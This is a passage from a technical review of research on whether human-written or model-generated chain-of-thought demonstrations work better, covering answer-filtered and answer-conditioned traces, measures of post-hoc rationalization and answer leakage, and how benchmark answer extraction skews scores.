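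The evidence is thin because the geometry test has only 479 questions, so the drops amount to 12 and 6 questions. If the two prompts' results are independent, the difference for Qwen3-14B has a standard error of about 2.9 points, which is larger than the drop itself. Going from 16 to 128 demonstrations raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 9.4 points with proper traces and 8.1 with useless copies, and Qwen3-14B's by 6.9 and 3.6. Much of the benefit of a longer prompt must therefore have come from something other than the matching traces, perhaps the extra questions and answers.

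The type of model also mattered. On classification tasks, such as sorting banking queries by topic, accuracy rose steadily as Chung and colleagues added demonstrations. On reasoning tasks, models without reasoning training, including Llama 3.3 70B, gave unstable results and often got worse with more demonstrations, while the reasoning models QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved. With 128 geometry demonstrations, turning off Qwen3-14B's own reasoning before the answer lowered its accuracy from 73.1% to 65.8%.

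Reasoning models' scores did not rise steadily with more demonstrations. Qwen3-14B scored 66.2%, 65.8% and 65.1% on geometry with 16, 32 and 64 demonstrations, and its score jumped only at 128. On DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels, its accuracy fell from 76.0% with 16 demonstrations to 72.7% with 128. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 76.0% on geometry with 16 dataset solutions and 75.8% with 128.

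Chung and colleagues also tried picking the demonstrations whose questions were most similar to each test question. This worked on the banking queries, where similar questions tend to share a label. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, the most similar examples did worse on average than the least similar ones or the original set. A question that looks similar can point to the wrong method. For example, one test question asks for a length in a right-angled triangle with a line drawn from its right angle to the opposite side. The search found a problem about triangles with 60-degree angles, where each length is half the previous one, but that shortcut doesn't work on the test question.

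The order of demonstrations can affect accuracy more than their source does. When Chung and colleagues arranged 64 geometry solutions so that the content changed gradually from one to the next, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 80.8%. This gain is larger than most of the differences in accuracy between dataset solutions and a model's own traces, so anyone comparing the two sources with a single order could easily reach the wrong conclusion about which is better.

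### Gold demonstrations against answer-filtered ones

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared hand-written demonstrations with answer-filtered traces on a wider range of tasks. The hand-written demonstrations came from earlier papers and included Wei and colleagues' eight arithmetic examples. For the mathematics traces, the model solved GSM8K's training questions, and Ye and colleagues kept the traces that reached the correct answer. For logic tasks, they did the same with DROP, a set of questions about short passages, many of them historical. The mathematics prompts had eight demonstrations and the logic prompts had three.

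| Test | Llama 3 8B, gold | Llama 3 8B, own | Qwen2.5 7B, gold | Qwen2.5 7B, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.00 | 81.88 | 87.04 | 91.58 |
| SVAMP (reworded arithmetic problems) | 81.30 | 84.80 | 93.40 | 93.90 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 75.32 | 76.88 | 81.90 | 86.54 |
| GSM-Symbolic with two added clauses | 32.04 | 36.92 | 58.24 | 58.12 |
| DROP (F1 score) | 76.47 | 74.99 | 79.19 | 72.73 |
| Date understanding | 73.20 | 53.60 | 79.20 | 75.60 |
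| Object counting | 86.00 | 77.60 | 77.20 | 79.60 |
| Word sorting | 54.00 | 50.80 | 29.20 | 22.00 |

The models' own traces won nearly everywhere in mathematics, and the gold traces won most of the logic tests. Before reading anything into Llama's gap on GSM8K, it helps to know how much of it could be chance. If we treat the two scores as coming from separate groups of 1,319 questions, the standard error of the difference is

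√[(0.790 × 0.210 + 0.8188 × 0.1812) / 1,319] ≈ 1.54 points.

The gap is 2.88 points, or about 1.9 standard errors. If the prompts were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Qwen's gap of 4.54 points is about 3.8 standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for it. A question-by-question comparison would probably be more precise.

However, the prompts differed in more than their traces. For each test question, Ye and colleagues picked the eight solutions from the model's own pool whose questions were most similar. The hand-written prompt was a fixed set from published work. The "own" prompt therefore had questions that came from the same dataset as the test and were chosen to suit each item, and both advantages are unrelated to who wrote the traces.

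In another experiment, Ye and colleagues randomly cut Llama's pool from 6,427 solutions to 3,913, and its GSM8K score fell from 81.88% to 79.15%. The gold prompt scored 79.00%, so the model-generated demonstrations led by only two questions. The traces in the smaller pool were no worse on average, so the drop suggests how much it matters to have more traces to choose from. On the GSM-Symbolic problems with two added clauses, the smaller pool still led by 3.2 points. Chung and colleagues found that choosing similar questions lowered scores on geometry problems, but GSM8K problems are simpler and may share more of their methods.

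On the logic tests, the gold demonstrations were instead the ones that matched the test questions more closely. The hand-written examples for date understanding came from that task, while the model's own traces were about DROP passages, and a passage about historical events is little help in learning to count back from a given date. Llama scored 53.6% with its own traces and 70.8% with zero-shot chain of thought, so the mismatched demonstrations lowered its score considerably. Qwen scored only 3.6 points lower with its own traces than with the gold prompt, which is within chance on 250 questions.

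The same thing happened when Ye and colleagues used Qwen's traces from CommonsenseQA. On CommonsenseQA, the model's traces scored 80.3% and the gold traces 79.5%. On the sports plausibility task, the model's traces scored 74.8% and the gold traces 86.8%.

DROP is the exception. The gold prompt scored higher there than the model's own traces, by 1.5 points for Llama and 6.5 for Qwen, even though the traces came from DROP's training questions and Ye and colleagues again picked the closest ones for each test question. The gold prompt's hand-written demonstrations may have shown a better method.

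### A stricter filter

Ye and colleagues mainly want a better way to filter a model's own traces. They argue that a correct final answer can't show whether the reasoning produced the answer or was made up afterwards. Their method, ECI2D, checks whether the reasoning also works on other questions. The model writes a trace and a matching program. Another prompt then puts the numbers from a similar question into the program without changing its structure. In mathematics, a trace stays in the pool only if its program gives the right answer to three such questions.

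For example, one problem has a farmer whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, so the program computes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18. A similar problem has a farm that produces 40 gallons of milk, uses 5 and 10, and sells the rest for 3 dollars a gallon. With these numbers, the same program computes (40 − 5 − 10) × 3 = 75, the correct answer. A trace that reached 18 by luck would probably fail this test.

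The filter kept traces for 52% of Llama's mathematics questions, compared with 86% for the answer filter. It raised scores on every test, but the gains on GSM8K were only 0.23 points for Llama and 0.16 for Qwen. Scores varied about as much when Ye and colleagues rebuilt the pool with new random samples. Qwen gained much more on DROP (7.8 points) and on the hardest GSM-Symbolic problems (7.2 points).

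Part of those gains came from the format. ECI2D puts the program into the prompt along with the trace, while the simpler method uses only the trace. In Ye and colleagues' control, which added programs but kept the answer filter, Qwen's DROP score rose from 72.7 to 79.2. The stricter filter added only another 1.3 points. On the hardest GSM-Symbolic problems, the program added 4.0 points and the filter added 3.2. But on GSM8K, programs lowered Llama's score from 81.9% to 73.4%, and the stricter filter brought it back up.

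Some of the baselines look doubtful too. When Ye and colleagues asked Llama for an answer without reasoning, it scored 7.0% on GSM8K but 70.1% on GSM-Symbolic, which consists of variants of the same problems. Either the model wrote out steps on only one of the tests or the scoring probably differed. Qwen's zero-shot score on GSM8K was 81.9%, about 10 points below its score with its own traces as demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues found that similar gaps in the same model family disappeared once the scoring program extracted zero-shot answers correctly. The comparison between gold and self-generated demonstrations is less vulnerable to this error because both prompts show the model how to end an answer.

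Gold examples looked even worse with reasoning models. Qwen3-8B scored 87.9% on GSM8K with no demonstrations, 84.4% with gold ones and 90.0% with its own. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 80.3%, 82.3% and 88.4% in the same three conditions. Again, only the models' own traces were selected by searching for similar questions.

### Writing an example and reading it back

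Gwak and colleagues asked whether models benefit from self-generated examples or from the act of writing them. In their *integrated* prompt, the model writes a problem similar to the test question, answers it and goes straight on to the test question. Their *decoupled* prompt gives the model a self-generated problem and answer as an example, but omits the request that produced them. For a question about putting 5 balls into 3 boxes, the model wrote one about 4 balls and 2 boxes, with the answer 16.

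All five models scored highest with the integrated prompt on both GSM8K and MATH. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 scored 57.9% with the integrated prompt, 49.1% with the decoupled prompt and 48.8% with no example. GPT-4o scored 54.6%, 50.5% and 49.9%, respectively. Gwak and colleagues also took the examples GPT-4o had written under the integrated prompt and gave them back to it as ready-made demonstrations. It then scored 52.2%, so better examples explain only part of the integrated prompt's advantage.

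Those scores are surprisingly low. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, scored 92.7% on GSM8K with ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations. Gwak and colleagues' scores are low because their main prompts told the models to give only the answer. The self-generated examples also contained only a question and an answer, with no trace. The main experiment therefore measures how well models calculate without writing anything down, and provides little evidence about traces.

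Banning reasoning may even exaggerate the value of writing an example, because a model that can't show its working might benefit from any text it writes first. Gwak and colleagues tested this by having Llama 3.3 70B write 50 random letters in place of a problem. It scored 33.8% on GSM8K, compared with 32.7% for zero-shot and 35.2% for the integrated prompt. When they asked the model to explain why it had created its problem, the integrated score rose from 35.2% to 45.5% and the decoupled score from 33.6% to 41.6%. The model could see the test question when it wrote those explanations, so they may have contained some of the reasoning that the prompt otherwise banned.

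In a smaller experiment, the models could reason step by step on MATH, and most of the gaps shrank. GPT-4o-mini scored 75.4% with no example, 76.6% with the integrated prompt and 72.9% with the decoupled one. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 78.2%, 79.1% and 78.7%. Reading back a self-generated example, as in the decoupled prompt, helped Gemini slightly but hurt GPT-4o-mini. None of these tests included a gold prompt.

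### Mistakes as demonstrations

Cui and colleagues compared human and model sources for a different part of the demonstration, the wrong solution. After each question, their prompts showed a wrong solution labelled as wrong, an explanation of the error, and then the correct solution. They made up the wrong solutions by hand in one version and took them from model outputs in the other.

On a task about a table of penguins, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 79.5% when the demonstrations contained only correct solutions, 87.7% when they also included handmade mistakes, and 89.0% when the mistakes were model-generated. In the same three conditions, DeepSeek 67B scored 81.5%, 82.9% and 88.4%, and Gemini Pro scored 81.5%, 82.9% and 85.6%. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.3% in all three. Cui and colleagues suggest that models learn more from mistakes they are likely to make themselves.

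That is plausible, but the test was small. The reported percentages fit a test of 146 questions (the paper gives 250), which would mean that DeepSeek answered only eight more questions correctly with model-generated mistakes, and GPT-3.5 only two more. People also wrote all the explanations of the errors. The choice of demonstration questions mattered more than the source of the mistakes. When Cui and colleagues ran the same task earlier with different demonstration questions and only correct solutions, GPT-4o-mini scored 91.1% instead of 99.3%, and DeepSeek scored 74.0% instead of 81.5%.

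### Why a model's own traces might work better

Chung and colleagues attribute their results to how closely a trace matches the way the model already writes. A model assigns high probability to each step of its own trace. A textbook solution may use an unfamiliar method or skip steps that the model would normally write. They compare this to teaching, where a good explanation starts from what the student can already follow.

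This would explain why traces with wrong answers still helped, but several results don't fit. Qwen3-8B did better with another model's traces than with its own in the shorter prompts, and both kinds usually beat the dataset's solutions. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, traces from stronger models usually beat the standard eight examples too. These results suggest that models may benefit from features common to model-written solutions, such as more detail or a familiar layout.

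Chung and colleagues also didn't measure the match directly. A simple way would be to calculate the average log-probability of each token in a trace,

(1 / |z|) · log p(z | x_i),

where |z| is the number of tokens. If match is what matters, traces with a higher average should make better demonstrations whoever wrote them.

Length may also explain why models scored lower with the gold prompt in mathematics. Ye and colleagues used Wei and colleagues' eight hand-written examples as that prompt, and *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues, 2025) found that these examples make models reason much more briefly. Showing them shortened the output more than sampling 256 solutions and keeping the shortest correct one. The models may have copied this short style and skipped useful steps.

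Munkhbat and colleagues then trained five small models on traces from different sources. Training changes a model permanently, so this is only indirect evidence about prompts, but it helps to separate the effect of length from the effect of match. Before this training, the models averaged 78.1% on GSM8K and wrote 242 tokens per answer. Training on human-written traces cut that to 128 tokens and lowered accuracy to 65.7%. Training on traces that the models themselves wrote after seeing the human examples cut it to 162 tokens and lowered accuracy only to 76.7%, so shorter reasoning alone need not reduce accuracy much.

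In two of their other results, the GSM8K answers were nearly equal in length. Models trained on GPT-4o's traces averaged 156 tokens and scored 76.4%, while models trained on their own shortest correct traces averaged 153 tokens and scored 75.9%, so a closer match between traces and model brought no benefit. On MATH, however, the models trained on their own traces scored 47.4% with 364 tokens, and those trained on GPT-4o's scored 40.4% with 400. The match may matter more on difficult problems, where solutions can differ more.

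Another possibility is that a model's own traces do well because they change its behaviour least. Dataset solutions would pull the model towards someone else's style, while its own traces would leave it reasoning much as it does without demonstrations. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that strong models gain little or nothing from demonstrations once answers are scored correctly. But it doesn't explain why Qwen3-14B's accuracy on number theory rose from 89.3% to 94.4% as Chung and colleagues showed it more of its own traces.

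The best-supported explanation for large gaps is how closely the demonstration questions match the test. The biggest differences in Ye and colleagues' results, up to 20 points, appeared where one prompt used examples from the task and the other didn't. Matching style or length seems to add a few points at most, apart from Llama's unstable geometry scores.

### The gold in model-generated traces

As with STaR, the model-generated traces in these comparisons often depended on gold material. Wang and colleagues noticed that their model copied patterns from the human traces in its prompt, such as a "The first... the second..." structure.

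Gold answers influence the model-generated demonstrations even more. Wang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both discarded traces that ended in a wrong answer. Ye and colleagues' stricter filter checks each mathematics trace against four gold answers, one for its own question and three for similar questions. Unlike answer-conditioned traces, these were generated without access to the answer, but selecting them still required an answer key. Of the comparisons with dataset solutions, only Chung and colleagues' uses traces that don't depend on an answer key, because they were left unfiltered.

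Keeping only the model-generated demonstrations with correct answers also limits how well a comparison can detect inflation. If both prompts use the same questions, their demonstrations end in the same correct answers, so any leak through those answers can inflate both scores.

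## Reasoning written with the answer already known

Many people who build demonstrations use answer-conditioned traces, in which a model is given the correct answer before it generates the steps. Nearly every trace therefore reaches that answer on the first try, which saves a lot of sampling. But the steps may only justify the answer the model was given.

### From STaR to demonstrations

*Rationale-Grounded In-Context Learning for Time Series Reasoning with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) traces this practice to a 2018 dataset whose human annotators saw the correct label before they explained it. Zelikman and colleagues introduced the version for language models in STaR and called it *rationalization*.

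STaR is a training loop in which the model attempts every question in a dataset, trains on the reasoning traces that reached the right answer, and repeats. Eventually the loop stalls, because a question the model always fails never yields a trace to learn from. Rationalization addresses this by giving the model a hint on the questions it failed and adding the new traces to the training set if they end at the right answer. On addition problems, the hint was the correct total. The model, GPT-J, started with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums, even with demonstrations. After 16 rounds of STaR, it scored 89.5% on sums of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a version trained without traces. Accuracy rose especially quickly with rationalization.

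STaR used hints only for questions the model had failed, and only to make training data. Later researchers gave hints for every question and put the resulting traces into prompts. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (2023), a model writes an explanation for each labelled example, and the explained examples serve as demonstrations. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the explanation as reasoning that justifies the example's label.

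Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, used this method for eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They wanted to replace 100 or 150 demonstrations with a short "cheat sheet" summary, and first needed an explanation of the reasoning for each demonstration. They gave GPT-4.1 three human-written examples in the order question, answer, explanation, followed by a new question and its answer, and had it write the explanation. The finished demonstrations put the explanation before the answer, so they don't show that GPT-4.1 already had the answer when it wrote the explanation.

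According to Honda and colleagues, writing reasoning traces with the answer already known can replace answer filtering and takes less compute, because one sample per question is enough. They found noticeably higher scores with these traces than with no traces, but they did not test traces written without the answer.

Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) used both traces written without the answer and traces written with it in *FEWMMBENCH*, a benchmark that tests 26 open models on questions about images. The source datasets had no traces, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, wrote an answer and an explanation for each demonstration. If the answer was wrong or the explanation incomplete, they inserted the correct label and had the model write a new trace. They say this keeps the demonstrations "faithful to the ground truth". Here "faithful" means that the traces agree with the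 label, not that they reflect how the model reached it.

Adding these traces to the demonstrations often lowered scores, so there is little sign of inflation here. The answer-conditioned traces may not have caused the drop, because the same prompts also contain ordinary traces and many of the tested models do best with no demonstrations.

The case for showing models the correct answer is that they otherwise write explanations that justify wrong ones. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports that explanations written without the correct label could contain faulty reasoning and end in the wrong answer, so every prompt in the study included the label. Adding eight good examples as well did not improve the explanations overall.

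### How much the answer shapes the steps

Giving a model a wrong answer can test whether it derives its answers or justifies the ones it is given. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes such a test on a teacher, a model that writes reasoning traces for a student model to learn from. The experimenters replaced the correct answer in the teacher's prompt with a random wrong one. The teacher's trace ended at that wrong answer 59.1% of the time, about 46 percentage points above chance. In one case, the correct option was C and the prompt gave A. The teacher wrote an argument that A was correct and that this ruled out B, C and D.

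*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) gives a more reassuring result. Teacher models explained how persuasive an image was, with and without the correct label in the prompt, and the two explanations had an average semantic similarity of 91.6%. But this comparison includes only cases where the teacher found the correct label without the hint, which is where a hint should matter least. STaR and *FEWMMBENCH* use hints mostly where the model has failed. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same image would also have a lot in common however the model produced them.

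Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured the answer's influence on each word as the model writes. Their *trajectory anchoring* score is

A_traj = (1 / |z|) · Σ_t [H(z_t | x, z_<t) − H(z_t | x, y, z_<t)],

where z_t is the next token, z_<t is the trace so far and H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about that token. The score is the average drop in uncertainty when the model can also see the answer y. If the model would have written much the same trace anyway, the score is near zero.

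Telling a model to withhold the answer can make its reasoning look less dependent on the answer while making it more dependent. Peng and colleagues tried the instruction "Reason step by step, but do not reveal the answer until the end." On their rescaled measures, overlap with the answer's wording fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, but trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5. They suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid mentioning it. Having the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then fill it in worked better, reducing trajectory anchoring to 33.3.

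### Traces that only restate the answer

Some traces reveal the answer without giving any reasoning for it. Suppose the question is where mushrooms stay fresh, and the answer is "refrigerator". The trace "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" only combines the question and answer into a statement. It would still score highly on a measure of how well a trace predicts its answer.

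Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, use such an empty trace as the baseline. They ask how much a trace R helps a model predict the answer Y, beyond what the empty trace B already gives away:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B).

V is a family of models, such as every version of one language model that training could produce. H_V(Y | B) is the lowest average −log p(Y) that any model in V can reach when predicting the answer from B. H_V(Y | R, B) is the same quantity when the model reads both R and B. The difference, called *conditional V-information*, is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer beyond what the restatement does.

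Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.6 after reading the restatement. Adding "Mushrooms spoil slowly in the cold, and a refrigerator is cold" raises this to 0.9, so the trace scores ln(0.9 / 0.6) ≈ 0.41. Repeating the restatement instead leaves the probability at 0.6, for a score of 0.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, point out that this breaks down on yes-or-no questions. There the restatement settles the answer, so H_V(Y | B) is already close to zero and a good trace has no uncertainty left to remove. They condition on the question X instead, and take the leaking parts of the trace, R_L, out of the calculation:

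S(R) = I_V(R \ R_L → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | R \ R_L, X).

The words that leak the answer often appear in the same sentence as the reasoning, so deleting them does not work well. RORA approximates the formula in three steps. First, a small model that is too weak to follow the reasoning predicts the answer from the trace alone, which reveals the words that leak it. Second, another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. Third, the final evaluator trains on all versions at once, so it learns to rely on the parts that stay the same.

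Jiang and colleagues tested this on StrategyQA. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and its human-written trace is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The middle column of scores below is REV, and the column before it measures only how much the trace helps predict the answer from the question.

| Trace | Prediction only | REV | RORA |
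|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts, plus a sentence giving the answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Only a sentence giving the answer | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

By the simplest measure, a bare "The answer is True" scores more than five times as high as the facts. REV also scores it higher. Only RORA gives the facts about the same score with and without the leaked answer, and its scores for individual traces correlated more strongly with human ratings than REV's did (0.36 versus 0.05).

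These measures detect empty traces, but they don't show whether the writer had seen the answer. Chen and colleagues found that a model's answer-conditioned traces scored 0.78 on a set of commonsense questions, close to the 0.79 for human-written ones. Traces the model wrote before choosing an answer scored 0.56. A high score also doesn't mean the reasoning is right. GPT-3 answered 77% of commonsense questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, yet their traces had average REV scores of 0.92 and 0.99, because the traces mostly supported whatever answer the model gave.

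### Matched pairs of correct traces

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) isolated the effect of the hint on training. Qwen3-8B wrote traces for the same maths problems under two prompts. The *blind* prompt contained only the problem, while the other also contained the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. Lee and colleagues sampled two traces per problem from each prompt, kept the first correct one, and used only the 935 problems with a correct trace from both prompts. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the blind traces and another on the traces written with the answer.

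To describe the traces, they defined the *answer-first rate*:

AFR = (1 / N) · Σ_i 1[pos(z_i) < 0.2].

Here pos(z_i) is the point where trace z_i first mentions the correct answer, as a fraction of the trace's length, and the bracket equals 1 if that point falls in the first 20%. The rate was 26.6% for blind traces and 47.4% for answer-conditioned ones. The blind rate is well above zero, probably because a model can solve an easy problem quickly and because the answer may be a small number that appears early for some other reason.

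The table shows each student's accuracy, averaged over three training runs. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and AIME is a difficult competition for high-school students. Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500.

| Test | Blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| MATH-500, easiest level only | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
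| AIME 2024–2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

The answer-conditioned traces were usually shorter, but that doesn't explain the loss. When Lee and colleagues cut the blind traces to match, the student trained on them still scored 95.0% on MATH-500. Part of the loss came from problems left unanswered. The student trained on answer-conditioned traces wrote more during the test and never produced an answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the student trained on blind traces.

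The wording of the prompt mattered more than the presence of the answer. Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible and changed only the instruction. Scores on MATH-500 fell by 16.2 points when the prompt asked for reasoning towards the answer, but by only 4.3 when it told the model to derive the answer from scratch and state it only at the end. With two more neutral instructions, they fell by 1.3 and 0.7. The true effect of showing the answer may be a little larger, because those last two students were trained with a memory-saving method, and a blind student trained the same way scored 96.2% in its single run. Measured against that score, the two losses would be 2.5 and 1.9 points, still far below 16.2.

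The derive-first instruction resembles the one that Peng and colleagues found unhelpful. In their training experiments, telling the model to hide the answer raised Qwen3-8B's AIME score only from 33.3% to 35.0% and lowered a larger model's score. But Lee and colleagues gave the model a short final answer, while Peng and colleagues gave it a whole reference response, often to an open-ended request. Asking the model to derive the answer, rather than just to hide it, may also help.

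Lee and colleagues then looked for the harmful traces within the answer-conditioned set. Training on the 438 that stated the answer early gave 64.2% on MATH-500, and training on the other 497 gave 86.2%. Differences between the problems seem to explain little of this gap, because blind traces for the same two groups of problems gave 94.0% and 94.8%. In another run, they deleted only the line that first stated the answer in each early trace, typically 1.4% of the text, and the score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%. This was still about 5 points below the score from blind traces, which suggests that the rest of the trace did some harm too.

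Using hints only where the model had failed, as STaR does, lowered scores less. When Lee and colleagues added these hinted traces to the ones written without the answer, so that hinted traces made up 45.8% of the set, the student's score fell from 95.2% to 91.2%. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) also reports that training entirely on explained answers lowers performance, but it found that replacing only the failed traces raised it. The two results may disagree because their baselines differ, since a hinted trace could easily be better than the wrong trace it replaces and still be worse than leaving the problem out.

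The harm also depends on the task. Lee and colleagues found a loss of 9 to 10 points in programming, where the hint was a reference solution, but no clear loss on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and GPQA. They attribute this to the tests needing little derivation, which is hard to accept for GPQA because its questions are graduate-level science. Before any training, Qwen3-8B scored 41.9% on GPQA in Lee and colleagues' set-up and 58.1% in Peng and colleagues'. Lee and colleagues' set-up may have elicited less reasoning, leaving less for the training to damage.

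### From training to prompts

All of these losses come from training, and Lee and colleagues did not use the traces as demonstrations. Training on 935 traces changes the model's weights to make it more likely to reproduce each trace, while eight demonstrations leave the weights unchanged. Qwen2.5 models also kept their scores even when the words of the demonstrated traces were in random order. A 16-point loss from answer-conditioned demonstrations would therefore be surprising in a strong model.

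Weaker models, which rely more on their demonstrations, could still learn to answer before reasoning. When Wei and colleagues put the trace after the answer in their demonstrations, LaMDA scored about as low on GSM8K as it did with no traces. An answer-conditioned trace that opens with the answer and then justifies it has nearly the same layout, so copying it would lower the score rather than inflate it.

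These traces also seem unlikely to inflate a score more than gold ones do, because a demonstration includes the answer to its own question no matter who wrote the trace.

The comparison would be easy to run because Lee and colleagues have released both sets of traces. A tester could take eight or sixteen problems, show a model the blind traces in one prompt and the answer-conditioned traces in another, and repeat this with different problems. A third prompt, with the early answer lines deleted, would show whether any difference comes from answering first.

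### Reading the answer off a trace

A trace for the test question itself is different, because the model may only need to find the answer in it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. (This is not the Cheng who tested demonstrations on Qwen2.5.) Three stronger models, the providers, wrote traces for a set of problems. The researchers cut each trace into ten parts and gave four weaker models, the receivers, the first part, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. In one condition the receiver had to answer at once, and in the other it could continue the reasoning first.

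Receivers given complete traces almost matched the providers, with an average gap of 0.17 points on AIME problems and 0.46 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with up to ten options. Qwen3-0.6B solved 15.6% of the AIME problems by itself, but with complete traces it came close to providers that solved 70% to 84%. Someone who saw only that score might think the small model had learned to follow difficult mathematics.

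The partial traces suggest a simpler explanation, that receivers gained mostly by extracting the answer from the trace. For each AIME trace, Cheng and colleagues recorded where the correct answer first appeared and where the receiver first got the problem right. When receivers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of first successes came at or after the point where the answer appeared. All four receivers also improved at nearly the same rate, although their abilities differed greatly.

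When receivers could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first successes came before the answer appeared in the trace. The receivers could probably have solved some of these problems anyway, since Qwen3-1.7B managed 45.6% without help. So Cheng and colleagues also examined 494 cases in which a receiver failed alone but succeeded with a partial trace that did not yet contain the answer. In about half, the trace had mainly supplied an approach, and in most of the rest it had supplied intermediate results. Such traces help with the reasoning itself, but they still inflate a score meant to show what the receiver can do unaided.

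The AIME figures are slightly uncertain because a program looked for the correct number anywhere in the trace. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a match can be accidental. An accidental match makes the answer seem to appear earlier than it did, which would make 94.5% somewhat too high and 88.1% somewhat too low.

On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first successes came before the answer appeared, even when receivers had to answer at once, presumably because the receivers already knew the answer or guessed it. In ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house, each answer has many parts. 40.1% of first successes came before the trace had stated the full answer in one place, but by the time of a first success, the trace had given an average of 82.8% of the parts. A check that looks only for the complete answer would miss most of this leakage.

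Lee and colleagues found that 41.9% of reasoning traces written with the answer already known mentioned it within the first 5% of the text, compared with 13.3% of traces written without knowing it. Removing the last line of a worked solution may therefore not remove the answer, so testers who give a model part of a solution need to know where the answer first appears.

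## Benchmark practice and reasoning models

Most readers learn about demonstrations only from a label next to a published score, such as "8-shot CoT", which means eight demonstrations with traces. The label omits who wrote the traces and how a program extracted the answers from the model's output. The extraction method can change a score far more than the demonstrations do.

### Fixed demonstrations

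In 2024, testers typically used eight demonstrations for GSM8K, four for MATH, three for each BIG-Bench Hard task and five for MMLU-Pro, and they usually kept the same set for every question and model. For GSM8K, many used Wei and colleagues' eight hand-written examples, while others took solutions from the training set. MATH comes with a written solution to every problem, which testers could reuse. Researchers wrote the BIG-Bench Hard traces by hand, including the faulty ones that Schaeffer and colleagues found. A fixed set makes models easier to compare, but if it suits some models better than others, every comparison has the same bias.

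Early signs suggested that these demonstrations added little. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompts and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it. They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found that few-shot chain of thought performed much like zero-shot. They had adapted their answer extraction to each dataset and model so that few outputs were unreadable, which removed the main advantage demonstrations had in the GSM8K scores that Cheng and colleagues later corrected.

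Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, looked more closely at GSM8K with three models from 2024: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the mathematics model Mathstral 7B. They drew demonstrations at random from the training set and averaged each score over ten runs. One set of prompts used the dataset's solutions, and another used answer-filtered traces from the model being tested. For the few-shot scores below, they asked the model to restate its final number so that it would not lose the point for omitting a closing phrase.

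| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Eight dataset solutions | 73.0% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
| Eight of the model's own traces, written after that instruction | 85.5% | 91.5% | 82.0% |

This comparison is cleaner than Ye and colleagues' because both kinds of demonstration are random draws from the same training set, although the answer filter removes questions the model got wrong. The gold traces scored 12.5, 5.1 and 2.2 points lower than the models' own. However, when Llama wrote its traces without the instruction, it scored 75.8%, 4 points below the gold prompt.

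With their own traces, the models also scored within 0.6 points of their bare-instruction scores in every case. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model's own traces do well because they change its behaviour least.

Pushkin and colleagues overstate one of the gaps. They give 83.4% as Qwen's best score with dataset solutions, but their table lists 87.6% with four demonstrations, only a point below the score with the question alone.

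The experimenters also scored answers with a common extraction rule that looks for the four hash signs GSM8K's solutions put before the final answer. Under this rule, Qwen scored 3.0% with one demonstration and 81.1% with sixteen. When they extracted the final number instead, it scored 86.9% and 84.5%. The large gain under the first rule is misleading because it came from Qwen learning to write the hash signs, and its accuracy at arithmetic fell by about 2 points.

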